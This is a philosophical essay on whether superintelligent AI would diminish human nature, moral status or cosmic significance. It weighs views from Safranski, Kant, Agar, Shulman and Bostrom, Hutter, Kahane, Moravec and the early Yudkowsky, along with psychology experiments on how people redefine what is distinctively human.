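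The argument would be valid if the essence of a human being consisted in being the *most* rational thing there is. But then whether you are human would depend on what else exists. If cleverer beings had lived in another galaxy for the last million years, nobody on Earth would ever have been human.

A more careful defender might say that reason comes in degrees, and that our reasoning would hardly count beside that of Chalmers's AI++, just as a mouse's hardly counts beside ours. Some words do work this way, since a man who is tall in one country may not be tall in another. But if "rational" works like "tall", it is a poor candidate for an essence, because a person's essence shouldn't depend on whom or what they are compared with. And much of what people mean by reason, such as the ability to see that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, doesn't depend on comparison.

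In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Sauchelli asks what "us" means in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it could not also include superintelligent systems. If we are essentially animals, no computer is one of us, but if we are essentially thinking things, some computers might be. In that case, the arrival of a greater intelligence would look less like a loss of the human essence than an increase in the number of beings who have it.

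### Freud's three humiliations and Safranski's fourth

People may still mind losing their claim to be special, even if they remain human. In 1917 Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-love, which a Bloomberg columnist summarises in Mint. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the universe, where people had imagined themselves to be. Darwin showed that humans and apes share ancestors. Freud considered the third blow to be his own discovery that the unconscious, rather than reason or will, guides our mental life.

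The German philosopher Rüdiger Safranski adds a fourth humiliation to Freud's list in his 2026 book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("the fourth humiliation"). He argues that machines made of dead matter will outdo people in many intellectual domains, perhaps all of them, so intelligence can no longer be what makes humans special. He finds it particularly embarrassing that humans built these machines. Fleischhacker, Ivkić and Roithmayr also propose AI as a possible fourth humiliation, which they say challenges human uniqueness in reason, freedom and moral standing. The historian Bruce Mazlish had already added machines to Freud's list in 1967.

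Freud's list shows what hurt people's feelings better than it shows what they lost. In the medieval picture of the universe, the centre was not a place of honour, and Dante put Satan there. Moving the Earth out into the heavens could have been seen as raising its status.

Safranski's humiliation also differs from the earlier ones. Copernicus and Darwin discovered what had been true all along, so people lost only a mistaken belief. But humans really have been the best reasoners on Earth, as far as anyone knows, and an intelligence explosion would end that. People who grieved over it would be grieving for something real, but they would have lost a rank. That would not change who they are, just as a champion who loses her title and misses it is still the same person.

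Safranski himself is an optimist. He thinks the earlier shocks led people to believe, wrongly, that intelligence makes them special, when it is spirit, or *Geist*, that does. This history is shaky, since Plato and Aristotle prized reason some two thousand years before Copernicus. In his view, AI may be intelligent, but it is not conscious and has no inner world in which to suffer, hope or fear. *The Fourth Offence*, uklitag's description of the book, adds that humans can reflect on their own behaviour and decide freely. Safranski worries that people will mistake the imitation for the real thing, like Nathanael in E.T.A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, who falls in love with Olimpia and goes mad when she turns out to be an automaton.

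The columnist objects that Safranski has no right to assume AI will never become conscious, given how little anyone knows about consciousness, but thinks the book succeeds anyway because it reassures people in an anxious time. That judgment is too generous, because the reassurance depends on machines having no inner life. It is only as strong as the evidence for that, and people would need it most if the evidence began to weaken.

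It is also hard to distinguish humans from animals by *Geist*. If it means the ability to suffer and fear, dogs have it. If it also requires reflection on one's own conduct, dogs are probably excluded, but reflection is a use of reason, which Safranski wanted to get away from.

### Freedom, the body and other people

The essay in Aeon draws on Kant and Hegel, who held that freedom is what makes humans unique. For Kant, a free being can step back from its desires and act on a principle it gives itself. A hungry dog may leave meat on the table because it expects a scolding, while a hungry person may leave it because the meat belongs to someone else. Hegel added that people become free only among others who recognise them as free.

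Our freedom suffers less than our intelligence from comparison with a smarter being. A patient with a brilliant doctor can still refuse an operation, and the refusal is no less the patient's own. But machines might also be free. Kant thought that the capacity for freedom came with reason, and that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. The essay endorses this possibility. It divides freedom into wisdom, creativity and autonomy, in the hope that engineers could build "artificial souls" to join people in the pursuit of truth, beauty and right. Freedom is also hard to defend as the human essence because newborn babies are plainly human but cannot act on principles.

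Others, such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, start from the body. Dreyfus argued that people cope well with unfamiliar situations because their bodies shape what they can do and their needs connect their projects. A program that can make coffee with a robot arm in a laboratory may fail in an ordinary kitchen, where the machine is different and the cups are in another place, while a person who wants coffee can usually see what matters. Dreyfus concluded that machines without bodies and needs would never match us. This is a prediction about performance, so engineers can refute it, and language models already write fluently without bodies or needs.

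Someone can give up Dreyfus's prediction and still hold that having a living body is essential to being human. Better machines wouldn't refute that claim, but it doesn't make humans unique, since animals have living bodies too. Mortality also matters to human life, but it doesn't seem essential to being human. People who know their time is short have to choose what to do with it, which gives their choices a weight that those of an immortal might lack. But if doctors found a cure for ageing, a woman who took it at forty would still be her parents' daughter, and it would be odd to say she was no longer human.

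The Catholic Church has tried to combine these ideas. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, keeps the old definition of the human being as rational but broadens "rational" to include willing, loving, choosing and desiring, along with the bodily functions that go with them. It describes body and soul as a single nature and says that intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue and solidarity with others. It also says that people can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and that no device working only with data can match this.

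They also write that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly". On this view, people who reason poorly are as fully human as those who reason well, so people would remain fully human even if machines reasoned better than they do.

The note's argument is weaker on what AI lacks. In one paragraph it says only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or establish authentic relationships, which a future system might change. Elsewhere it treats the gap as permanent, because AI has no body and no heart open to truth and goodness. That claim depends on a theology that grounds human relationships in the life of God, which many readers don't share. Without the theology, relationship is a weaker candidate for what makes us human, because elephants and wolves also depend on their ties to one another, and a hermit is still human. Pope Leo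 XIV has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the upheavals of industrial labour.

### Choosing the essence after the fact

A sceptic will notice that people tend to start treating love and the enjoyment of sunsets as essential to being human at about the time that computers learn to do logic. People had similarly long defined man as the toolmaker, but when Jane Goodall reported in 1960 that chimpanzees made tools, her mentor Louis Leakey replied that scientists would now have to redefine "tool", redefine "man" or accept chimpanzees as humans. USC Dornsife's *What It Means to Be Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives more cases, including dolphins that call one another by name. Humans have so many traits that, whatever an animal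 or a machine turns out to do, people will be able to call one of the remaining traits their essence.

The objection is only partly right about the history. Kant wrote about freedom in the eighteenth century, and the Christian doctrine of body and soul is much older, so nobody invented these answers to set humans apart from computers. But people may be choosing among them after the fact, since a person can name freedom as the human essence this year and relationships the next.

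A conclusion can be true even if people have a self-serving reason to reach it. Losing a monopoly on an ability can show people what they had valued all along. When pocket calculators arrived, mathematicians said that arithmetic had never been central to their subject, and they were right, even though the claim suited them.

A better test of a proposed human essence is whether someone would still hold to it if a machine acquired it. Suppose a man says that love makes us human. If he would abandon that view once a machine could love, he was only looking for something unique to people, and he may have to look again as machines gain other abilities. If he would keep it, his view never depended on what machines could do, so he had no need to insist that they can't love.

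### Santoro and Monin's experiments

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether people change their idea of what makes us human as AI advances. They had noticed that after a computer program beat the best players of the board game Go, people talked about what AI still couldn't do. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 human attributes. They thought AI shared ten of these, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. They thought the other ten were distinctive of humans, including having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having relationships. To check the division, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

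Then about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did. Santoro and Monin call this the "AI effect", and they found it again when they simply told participants that AI was improving. They ran four experiments after the initial survey, with nearly 5,000 participants, according to their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Neither account gives the size of the effect.

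The researchers had also expected people to see the attributes that AI shares as less essential to being human, but they didn't. Santoro told Simmons that people still saw logic, for example, as part of human nature even though machines now do it better. The participants seem to have distinguished what is essential to humans from what humans do best, which the rational-animal argument confuses. They did less well at distinguishing what is essential from what is unique, since news about machines should not make love any more essential to people.

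Xu, Li and colleagues found something different in China. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), they describe three experiments with 920 people on agency, which here means the capacity to think and act, including planning and communicating. In one, 240 people read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots still had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven such abilities on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The averages were:

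| What participants read | Average rating of agency |
|---|---|
| Robots have little agency | 5.20 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have a lot of agency | 4.65 |

The gap between the last two rows is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect for this kind of experiment. Xu and colleagues found the same fall in a second experiment with 350 people. People who had read about highly capable robots also agreed more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring.

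This looks like the demotion that Santoro and Monin predicted but failed to find, though the scale makes it hard to tell. A rating of 4 meant that an ability was equally essential to humans and robots. Someone who had just read how well robots plan might move towards 4 because planning now seemed more essential to robots, not because it seemed less essential to people. Even in the bottom row, the average stayed on the human side of 4. These experiments are related to Santoro and Monin's but don't replicate them, because participants answered a different question.

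Other research suggests that people don't always respond to AI by trying to distinguish themselves from it. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that after exposure to language models, people rated their own minds more highly but saw mental attributes as less unique to humans. These views are at least consistent, since a person can have an impressive capacity that something else also has.

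*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) describes the opposite bias, in which people reason that if language models can speak like humans, perhaps humans think like language models. When the linguist Emily Bender argued that such models are "stochastic parrots", which produce predictable words without meaning, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was one too, "and so r u". The inference is a bad one because very different processes can produce similar results, as with the flight of aeroplanes and sparrows.

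Whether an AI challenges people's sense of what makes them human may depend on which ability it has. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests, in Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*, that people identify more readily with language models than with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they already thought language was one of the things that made them special. Hardly anyone has felt insulted by AlphaFold, although it does something no unaided person can do.

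How far a machine surpasses us may also matter. PsyPost reports on experiments in which people who watched a robot dance, which made it seem to have feelings, became more willing to accept harsh treatment of workers, such as invasive tracking, than people who watched a robot do parkour. In a further experiment with 451 participants, the effect reversed when researchers described the robot as having superhuman abilities, and the dancing robot then made people seem *more* human. If this carried over to superintelligence, a machine far beyond us might disturb our picture of ourselves less than one that was nearly our equal. But the superhuman abilities in the experiment were infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, which people don't regard as central to being human.

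All these experiments measure what people believe about human nature. Even if everyone came to regard humour as essential to being human, a person without a sense of humour would be as human as before.

### Whether there is an essence to lose

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in 1986 that the search for a human essence was a mistake. He thought a species was more like a family, in which an animal belongs by descent, whatever traits it has. Before Darwin, it was natural to think of a species as a kind, like gold, whose members all share some defining property. On Hull's view, a child who never learns to speak is human because her parents were, while a creature that evolved separately on a distant planet would not be human even if it looked and reasoned exactly like us.

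Hull allowed that some traits might be both universal among humans and unique to them, but he thought this would be a temporary accident, since species vary and evolution acts on that variation. He was therefore uneasy about basing anything as important as human rights on a shared nature. If he is right, humans have no essence for machines to take away, and the rational-animal argument fails at its first premise.

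One reply is that Hull has only shown where the essence lies. If nothing could be human without human ancestors, then ancestry is essential to being human. But no machine could threaten that essence, however intelligent, because nothing that happens now can change anyone's ancestry. Ancestry also offers little guidance on how to live, which is what Aristotle wanted from an essence.

Another reply is that "human" in these debates has always meant something like "person", not a member of a biological species. But persons need not belong to our species, so a defender who gives this reply will find it hard to state the worry that machines would take away something distinctively *human*.

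The philosopher Edouard Machery replied to Hull in 2008. He agreed that there is no essence that all and only humans share, but thought that biologists and psychologists could still talk sensibly about human nature. He defined it as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. By this definition, walking on two legs is part of human nature, even though some people can't walk and birds also walk on two legs. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, no matter how many people hold it, because they learn it from experience.

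Machery's definition describes what is typical of humans, so it can't determine who counts as human or what anyone ought to do. It also seems to leave out evolved traits that only some people have, such as the ability to breastfeed. Hull could fairly say that it summarizes how most humans happen to be now, and that calling it "human nature" encourages people to expect more from it.

But Machery's account does allow reasoning to be part of human nature without being universal, unique or unsurpassed. Most people can plan and draw inferences, partly because of how their ancestors evolved, and this would remain true even if a machine did it far better. An intelligence explosion could still alter human nature in this sense, but only by changing people themselves, for example if it led to a genetic treatment that removed the capacity for fear from nearly everyone.

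## Human worth: whether people would matter less beside a greater intelligence

People could stay fully human after an intelligence explosion and still come to matter less. A dog that lives among humans loses nothing of its own nature, but most people think that a rescuer who can save only one of them should save a child before a dog. One argument puts humans in the dog's place:

1. Humans matter more than mice because humans have greater mental capacities.
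2. Machines will have far greater mental capacities than humans.
3. So machines will matter more than humans.

In this argument, mattering means having moral status, and one being can supposedly have more of it than another. Whether it follows that people would matter less beside a greater intelligence depends on how moral status is related to capacity, which the premises leave open.

### Scales and thresholds

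On a **scalar view**, moral status rises with capacity. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes one such view, defended by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, on which an elephant's interests count for more than the comparable interests of a lizard. In the simplest version, status is proportional to capacity. If a person has 100 units of capacity and a machine has 10,000, the machine's interests count for as much as those of 100 people, so a rescuer who could save either the machine or 99 people from a fire should save the machine.

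On a **threshold view**, every being with enough of the capacity has the same status, and having more makes no difference. Likewise, an eighty-year-old is much further past the voting age than a twenty-year-old, but each has one vote. If the threshold is 50 units, a mouse falls below it, and the person and the machine are both above. The machine's claim equals one person's, so the rescuer should save two people before the machine.

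So someone can agree that humans outrank mice and still deny that machines would outrank humans. The argument needs a scalar view, and a scalar view also ranks people against one another. Suppose that one neighbour has 120 units and another has 80:

| How status depends on capacity | Machine (10,000) compared with a person (100) | Neighbour with 120 compared with neighbour with 80 |
|---|---|---|
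| In proportion | 100 times the status | 1.5 times |
| By the square root | 10 times | 1.22 times |
| Same for everyone above 50 | Equal | Equal |

The square root stands for any rule under which each increase in capacity adds less worth than the one before. The numbers are invented, since there is no agreed scale of intelligence, but other numbers would lead to the same difficulty. If every difference in capacity counts, some people matter more than others, yet hardly anyone believes that a quick-witted person's pain matters one and a half times as much as a slower person's.

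Many philosophers think the threshold for moral status is only vague, meaning that some cases are neither clearly above it nor clearly below. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that it is also arbitrary, because nobody can justify putting it at one level rather than another nearby, and that an arbitrary threshold should not make a huge difference to anyone's status. The paper's example puts the threshold at 5, a dolphin at 4 and a three-year-old child at 6. If the child's status can be only modestly higher than the dolphin's, persons cannot all be equal and also be far superior to every other animal.

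This makes it awkward to believe both that humans are far superior to dolphins and that all persons are equal, but it gives little support to the argument from rank. Someone can give up the first belief and keep the second, which would then apply to any machine that was a person.

Ranking by capacity also conflicts with what people believe about some humans. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009) discusses people whose mental capacities and potential have, from birth, been no higher than those of the most developed animals. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody suggests killing one of these people for their organs, even to save several others. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile these beliefs, and that the difficulty should move campaigners for the rights of the severely disabled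 to stop eating meat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive. But anyone who regards these people as everyone else's equals already believes that human status does not depend on mental capacity, and so has no reason to accept the premise about mice as it stands.

### Whether anything could rank above a person

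The philosopher Allen Buchanan defended the threshold view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He wrote about people who improve their minds with genetic or other technology, but his point applies to machines too. For Buchanan, persons are beings who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for themselves. Someone who did these things superbly would be an enhanced person with the same status as everyone else. He allows that a higher status may be conceivable but finds the idea unconvincing until somebody can describe what would earn it.

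The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that beings of higher moral status, whom he calls post-persons, are probably possible. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2012), he compares persons to the intermediate class at a language school. Some students barely escaped the beginners' class and others nearly made the advanced one, but they all get the same lessons. A big enough improvement would still move a student up. Moral status might similarly stay the same across the human range but rise with a leap far beyond it. If so, the objection about the two neighbours would not defeat the argument from rank.

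McMahan suggests that the higher status could involve stronger protection against being killed for the benefit of others. This is possible because the protection that persons have is very strong but not absolute. Many people think, for example, that it would be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent person to save ten thousand, say, it might still be wrong to sacrifice one post-person to save them.

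Agar admits that nobody can say what would make something a post-person, a being with higher moral status than a person. He expects this, because anyone who fully understood a higher kind of practical reasoning could reason that way, and so would already be a post-person. As evidence that such a status exists, he points out that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no known upper limit, so he thinks it would be surprising if there were three levels from rocks up to humans and none above.

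The progression from rock to sheep to person is weaker evidence than it looks that a greater intelligence would matter more than people. A sheep differs from a rock because it can feel, and a person differs from a sheep because a person can act on reasons. Each step adds a new capacity. If the pattern continues, a fourth level would need another, and a machine that did more of the same reasoning, faster and with fewer mistakes, would not have one.

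Agar also says that people should defer to sincere beings who understand morality better than they do, just as he takes mathematicians' word that 0.999... equals 1. This is reasonable, but intelligence alone isn't enough to justify such deference. An agent that scored well on the Legg-Hutter measure would be good at achieving its goals, whatever they were, but might be a poor guide to right and wrong. Nobody knows what a machine with real moral insight would conclude, and it might agree with Buchanan.

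If post-persons did exist, Agar thinks, they could be entitled to use humans roughly as humans use monkeys. He considers why doctors may not kill one patient to find a cure for others, even when the benefits would be enormous. The reason could be that patients have the capacity for practical reason, which they would keep if post-persons arrived, or that they have the highest status of anyone involved, which they would then lose. Agar prefers the second explanation because people already sacrifice things of lower status for those of higher status, as when they feed carrots to rabbits or carry out painful experiments on monkeys to help human patients.

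But those examples fit both explanations. Carrots can't feel and monkeys can't debate what they owe to one another, so they lack the capacities that are supposed to protect a being, and they also rank below whoever benefits. To decide between the explanations, we would need a case in which beings with practical reason were outranked, and there has never been one. *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an article from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, takes the opposite view from Agar and argues that a morally advanced alien species would not experiment on a moral species like ours. Agar's examples also assume that experiments on monkeys are permissible, and someone horrified by his conclusion about humans could take it as a reason to reconsider that assumption.

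Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons, since their needs would take precedence over ours and nobody is obliged to create beings with such needs. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but denies that creating them would be wrong.

### Dignity and price

Kant offers a reason to think that nothing could rank above a person. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguishes price from dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant says that skill, hard work, and even wit and a lively imagination have a price. He reserves dignity for morality and for beings capable of it.

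On Kant's account, the talents in which machines might outdo people never gave people their worth. An accountant whose skills lose their market value has lost something with a price, but still has the same dignity. Since Kant ties dignity to the capacity for morality and not to the human species, a machine that could act on moral principles would have dignity too. But it could not have 100 times as much as a person, because dignity has no equivalent and so cannot be a multiple of another value.

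Agar suggests that Kant's view could be right for a world that contains only persons and lower beings, but need correction once post-persons exist. This correction would change Kant's view more than it seems to, because a worth that has no equivalent only until something better exists is, in Kant's terms, a very high price rather than a dignity.

Kant's view makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five people rather than one, since it holds that every person's worth is beyond comparison. A Kantian can still say, without adding up their worth, that each of the five has a claim to be rescued. The view also implies that humans who will never be able to act on principles, such as some of those McMahan discusses, lack dignity unless they have it on some other ground.

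### Intelligence without consciousness

A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than a mouse, but only the mouse can be tortured, and it would be wrong to do so. The mouse has moral status because things can go well or badly for it, which most philosophers think requires some kind of feeling. A machine at Chalmers's level of AI++ might feel nothing and so have no more status than the calculator. People would then have a duty to be careful around it, as they do around a dam, but only for the sake of those it might harm.

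Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence would be conscious, so a highly intelligent machine without consciousness would never exist. He offers this as a personal belief, and no accepted test could confirm it. Kagan, contrary to the usual view, thinks an unconscious machine might have moral status if it were an agent with aims of its own. But even then it would matter because it had aims, as a tortoise does when it tries to reach food, and it is not obvious why pursuing them brilliantly should make it matter more.

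### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Equal status does not guarantee equal shares. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient with a crushed leg rather than the one with a sprained wrist because the first has more at stake, and nobody thinks the second matters less.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could have vastly more at stake than humans. A super-patient, in their terms, is a being with superhuman moral status, and a super-beneficiary is one that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. They regard super-patients as controversial and mostly discuss super-beneficiaries, a less pejorative name for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called utility monsters.

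Some of the examples require only efficient or fast hardware. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for every human month. A mind on faster computers might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Other examples depend on what a mind can feel or want. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made pain more intense than pleasure because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance. And if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind could be very easy to satisfy, for example if it wanted only that at least fourteen stars exist.

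Intelligence plays almost no part in these examples. A dim but blissful mind would have a strong claim on resources, while a brilliant one that felt and wanted nothing would have none. Shulman and Bostrom even consider that well-being might grow more slowly with a mind's size than the resources needed to build it, in which case the best use of resources would be a vast number of tiny minds. Intelligence does help on theories that count knowledge and achievement as parts of a good life, since a more capable mind could have more of both. Even on those theories, it counts because it makes the machine's life better, as happiness or friendship could for a mind of ordinary ability.

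*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also distinguishes between creating more minds and making a single mind better at turning resources into well-being. Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying among the ways to create super-beneficiaries, but copying only adds more minds. A group of people can already outweigh one person without making that person matter less than anyone in the group.

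Large numbers of copied digital minds could still be a serious practical problem. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if copies had the same right as humans to a basic income, the equal payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. They suggest a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. This would sacrifice almost none of the total well-being that a utilitarian wants to maximize, and people could still be far richer than today if digital minds made the economy large enough.

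### Williams on taking the human side

Humans might also be entitled to favour humans, whatever the result of an impartial calculation. Williams argues for this in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*. He says people can care specially about human beings without thinking humans are important to the universe. Humans matter to humans, and the fact that a human being is trapped in a burning building is already a reason to help. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thinks the charge assumes a neutral point of view from which to rank every kind of being, and that no such point of view exists.

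He imagines superior aliens who conclude, with the best intentions, that the world would go better without us. He thinks the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research quotes a passage in which he also warns that "hopes for self-improvement can lie dangerously close to the risk of self-hatred".

Williams's argument would justify people in resisting a superintelligence that claimed the right to dispose of them, even if they couldn't refute that claim. It does not show that they would matter as much as the machine. A father who pulls his own daughter from the water first isn't claiming that she is worth more than the other children, and a machine might have the same kind of reason to favour machines.

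The argument also has to avoid justifying other loyalties, since white supremacists have also asked people which side they were on. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against this comparison and against the complaint that species membership is morally arbitrary. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious. They note that states already favour their own citizens over needier foreigners, but also ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. If people may favour whoever shares their social life, as some philosophers suggest, then a digital assistant that has worked with a family for years might have a better claim to that family's favour than a distant human stranger.

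### Cheap copies and the price of a life

Cheap copying is the reason for Hutter's prediction that individual lives will lose value. His argument, which he applies mainly to software minds, goes roughly as follows:

1. Society values a life because it is expensive and laborious to replace.
2. Copying will make software minds almost free to replace.
3. So an individual life will become less valuable.

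As a prediction about attitudes, this could well come true. People take risks in video games that they would never take on a real road, because they can start again. Hutter expects people with backups to behave the same way, and he doubts that laws against experimenting on intelligent software would emerge. But he also writes that it "may be ethically acceptable" to freeze, modify or kill AIs at will if they are abundant or have backups. That is a claim about what is permissible, and a forecast of what people will care about can't support it, just as a country's indifference to its prisoners would not make it acceptable to starve them.

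Hutter's ethical claim follows from his forecast only if we assume that a life is worth what it costs to replace. His own examples are about price. Cheap machines reduced the value of physical labour, and printing reduced the value of handwritten copies. He adds that governments will stop paying his salary once a digital version of him can do the same research for almost nothing. They might be right to stop, but that would not make it permissible to kill him. Printing also made books cheaper without making their contents any less worth understanding.

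Replacement cost is the wrong measure of a person's worth. A girl conceived after years of fertility treatment cost far more to bring into the world than a cousin conceived without it, but she does not matter more. Abundance by itself doesn't seem to lower anyone's worth either. There are about five times as many people as in 1900, and it would be strange to conclude that each person matters a fifth as much.

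Backups are a better case for Hutter, because they could change what is permissible. Suppose a software mind saves a copy of itself every night and has a fatal accident one afternoon. If the restored copy is the same person, as Hutter's own view of identity implies, that person has lost less than a day. The accident was less serious than a death, but only because it destroyed so little, and the life that continues is worth as much as before. If the restored copy is a new person with the same memories, then the one who had the accident is dead despite the backup. Neither answer makes life less valuable. Backups would not make cruelty acceptable either, since restoring someone does not undo the pain they have already felt.

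Copies also become different people, or at least different subjects, once their experiences differ. If a woman wakes up beside an exact copy of herself, only one of them may have a headache, and only one will get the phone call from their mother. If somebody then killed the original, an employer who needed a translator might not notice the difference. Her friends might come to love the copy as well, or might find that she was not the person they missed, but in neither case would they have their friend back. The woman who died would have lost everything she was going to do, and that would be true even if she had no friends to miss her.

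Shulman and Bostrom also start from the premise that digital minds can be copied cheaply, but they reach almost the opposite conclusion. They expect economic pressure to lead to obsolete minds being deleted and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware, so a mature mind capable of living for a very long time might exist only briefly. If dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, or unfair when others get to live out their lives, such a mind could have an especially strong claim to more time.

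## Cosmic significance and the idea that humanity exists to create its successors

A person can have full moral status and still be a very small part of everything that matters. The existence of billions of other people does not justify ignoring her screams, but her importance in the universe as a whole is a separate question. People often have this cosmic importance in mind when they feel small under a night sky or beside the idea of a superintelligence.

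### Kahane on value and significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) distinguishes value from significance. A pain is bad because of what it is like to feel it, so it is just as bad in an infinite universe as in a small one. Significance also depends on what else exists. Something is significant if it has, or brings about, enough value to make a real difference, so that it deserves attention. If someone with a stain on their suit has just witnessed a terrible accident, the stain is as bad as before, but it has become insignificant and they would be wrong to dwell on it.

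A thing's cosmic significance is the attention it deserves from someone who takes account of everything in the universe. Humans might seem to deserve none, since the observable universe contains about 300 sextillion stars. But nearly all of it is empty or lifeless, and a dead planet doesn't compete with anyone for concern. Kahane argues:

1. Human lives have value.
2. If there is no life beyond Earth, nothing else in the universe has nearly as much value.
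3. So if there is no life beyond Earth, humans are immensely significant.

Animals also have value, which complicates the second premise. Kahane relies on the common belief that human intelligence makes possible a superior kind of value, or at least a greater capacity for well-being. A few philosophers think that a beautiful canyon is valuable even if nobody sees it. Kahane replies that there are probably trillions of splendid canyons on other planets, and it would be absurd to feel insignificant because of them.

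Williams thought the idea of cosmic significance was confused. According to Aeon's *Just a recent blip in the cosmos, are humans insignificant?* (2017), he held that something like Mozart's *Requiem* is valuable only because people judge it to be, so nothing can be either important or unimportant to the universe. Kahane answers that even if all value comes from people's attitudes, they can still compare how much things matter across the universe, just as someone who thinks humans invented mathematics can still use it to calculate the universe's age.

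Nobody knows whether humanity is alone in the universe or one of many civilisations. If there are many, humanity is much less significant, and its extinction would be "no more than a sad footnote", in the words of a 2016 blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre. If we are alone, human extinction might end all value in the universe.

Kahane also thinks that being rare would make humans more valuable, just as it makes the last surviving statue of its kind more valuable. This is doubtful for persons. If a shipwreck leaves one survivor, she isn't worth more than she was before the wreck, although more may now depend on her. Kahane's main argument doesn't need the claim about rarity, but without it he gives no way for new intelligent beings to reduce the value of humans, as opposed to their significance.

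### What machines would change

Elon Musk estimates that at least 99% of all future intelligence will be digital, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, a magazine essay on AI and human purpose. If he is right, humans would have at most 1% of the intelligence, leaving aside animals and aliens. They would still have all of the value if the machines felt nothing and had no value of their own, but at most 1% of it if value were proportional to intelligence.

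Even in the second case, no human life would have become worse. When a city grows up around a family's village, the family becomes a smaller part of the local population but doesn't lose anything it had.

For individuals, the change would be smaller still. Kahane thinks each of us is already insignificant, because there are billions of others. One person is about one part in eight billion of humanity. If machines had ninety-nine times as much value as all humans together, that person's share would be one part in 800 billion. Hardly anyone is motivated by the size of their current share, so a smaller one should not discourage them.

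Kahane's definition also counts the value that a thing brings about. Machines with no value of their own could therefore be highly significant, as an asteroid on course for Earth would be. And if humans created machines with good lives, they would have brought about all the value they no longer had a large share of. The possibilities are:

| | Machines have no value of their own | Machines have a great deal of value |
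|---|---|---|
| **No life beyond Earth** | Humans still have most of the value in the universe | Humans have a small part of it and created the rest |
| **Many other civilisations** | Humans are insignificant, as they were before | Humans are insignificant, and their machines may be too |

A share of total value makes sense only if the total is positive. If machines suffered enough to cancel out the good in human lives, the total would be zero and nobody could have a percentage of it. But Kahane's test of what deserves attention would still work, because that much suffering would deserve a great deal of attention.

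### Mind children, bootloaders and worthy successors

Some writers have concluded that creating greater minds is what humans are for. The best-known image of this idea comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to take over from biological humans and called them the children of our minds. Humans would benefit from their work for a while and then, like elderly parents, "silently fade away". Moravec did not think this would be a disaster, because the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us.

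Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, once wanted to bring it about as soon as possible. In a 1998 post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled reading Vinge's description of the singularity and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He called reaching the singularity the "Interim Meaning of Life" because people did not yet know the ultimate meaning, and a greater mind might find it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and actions needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue them.

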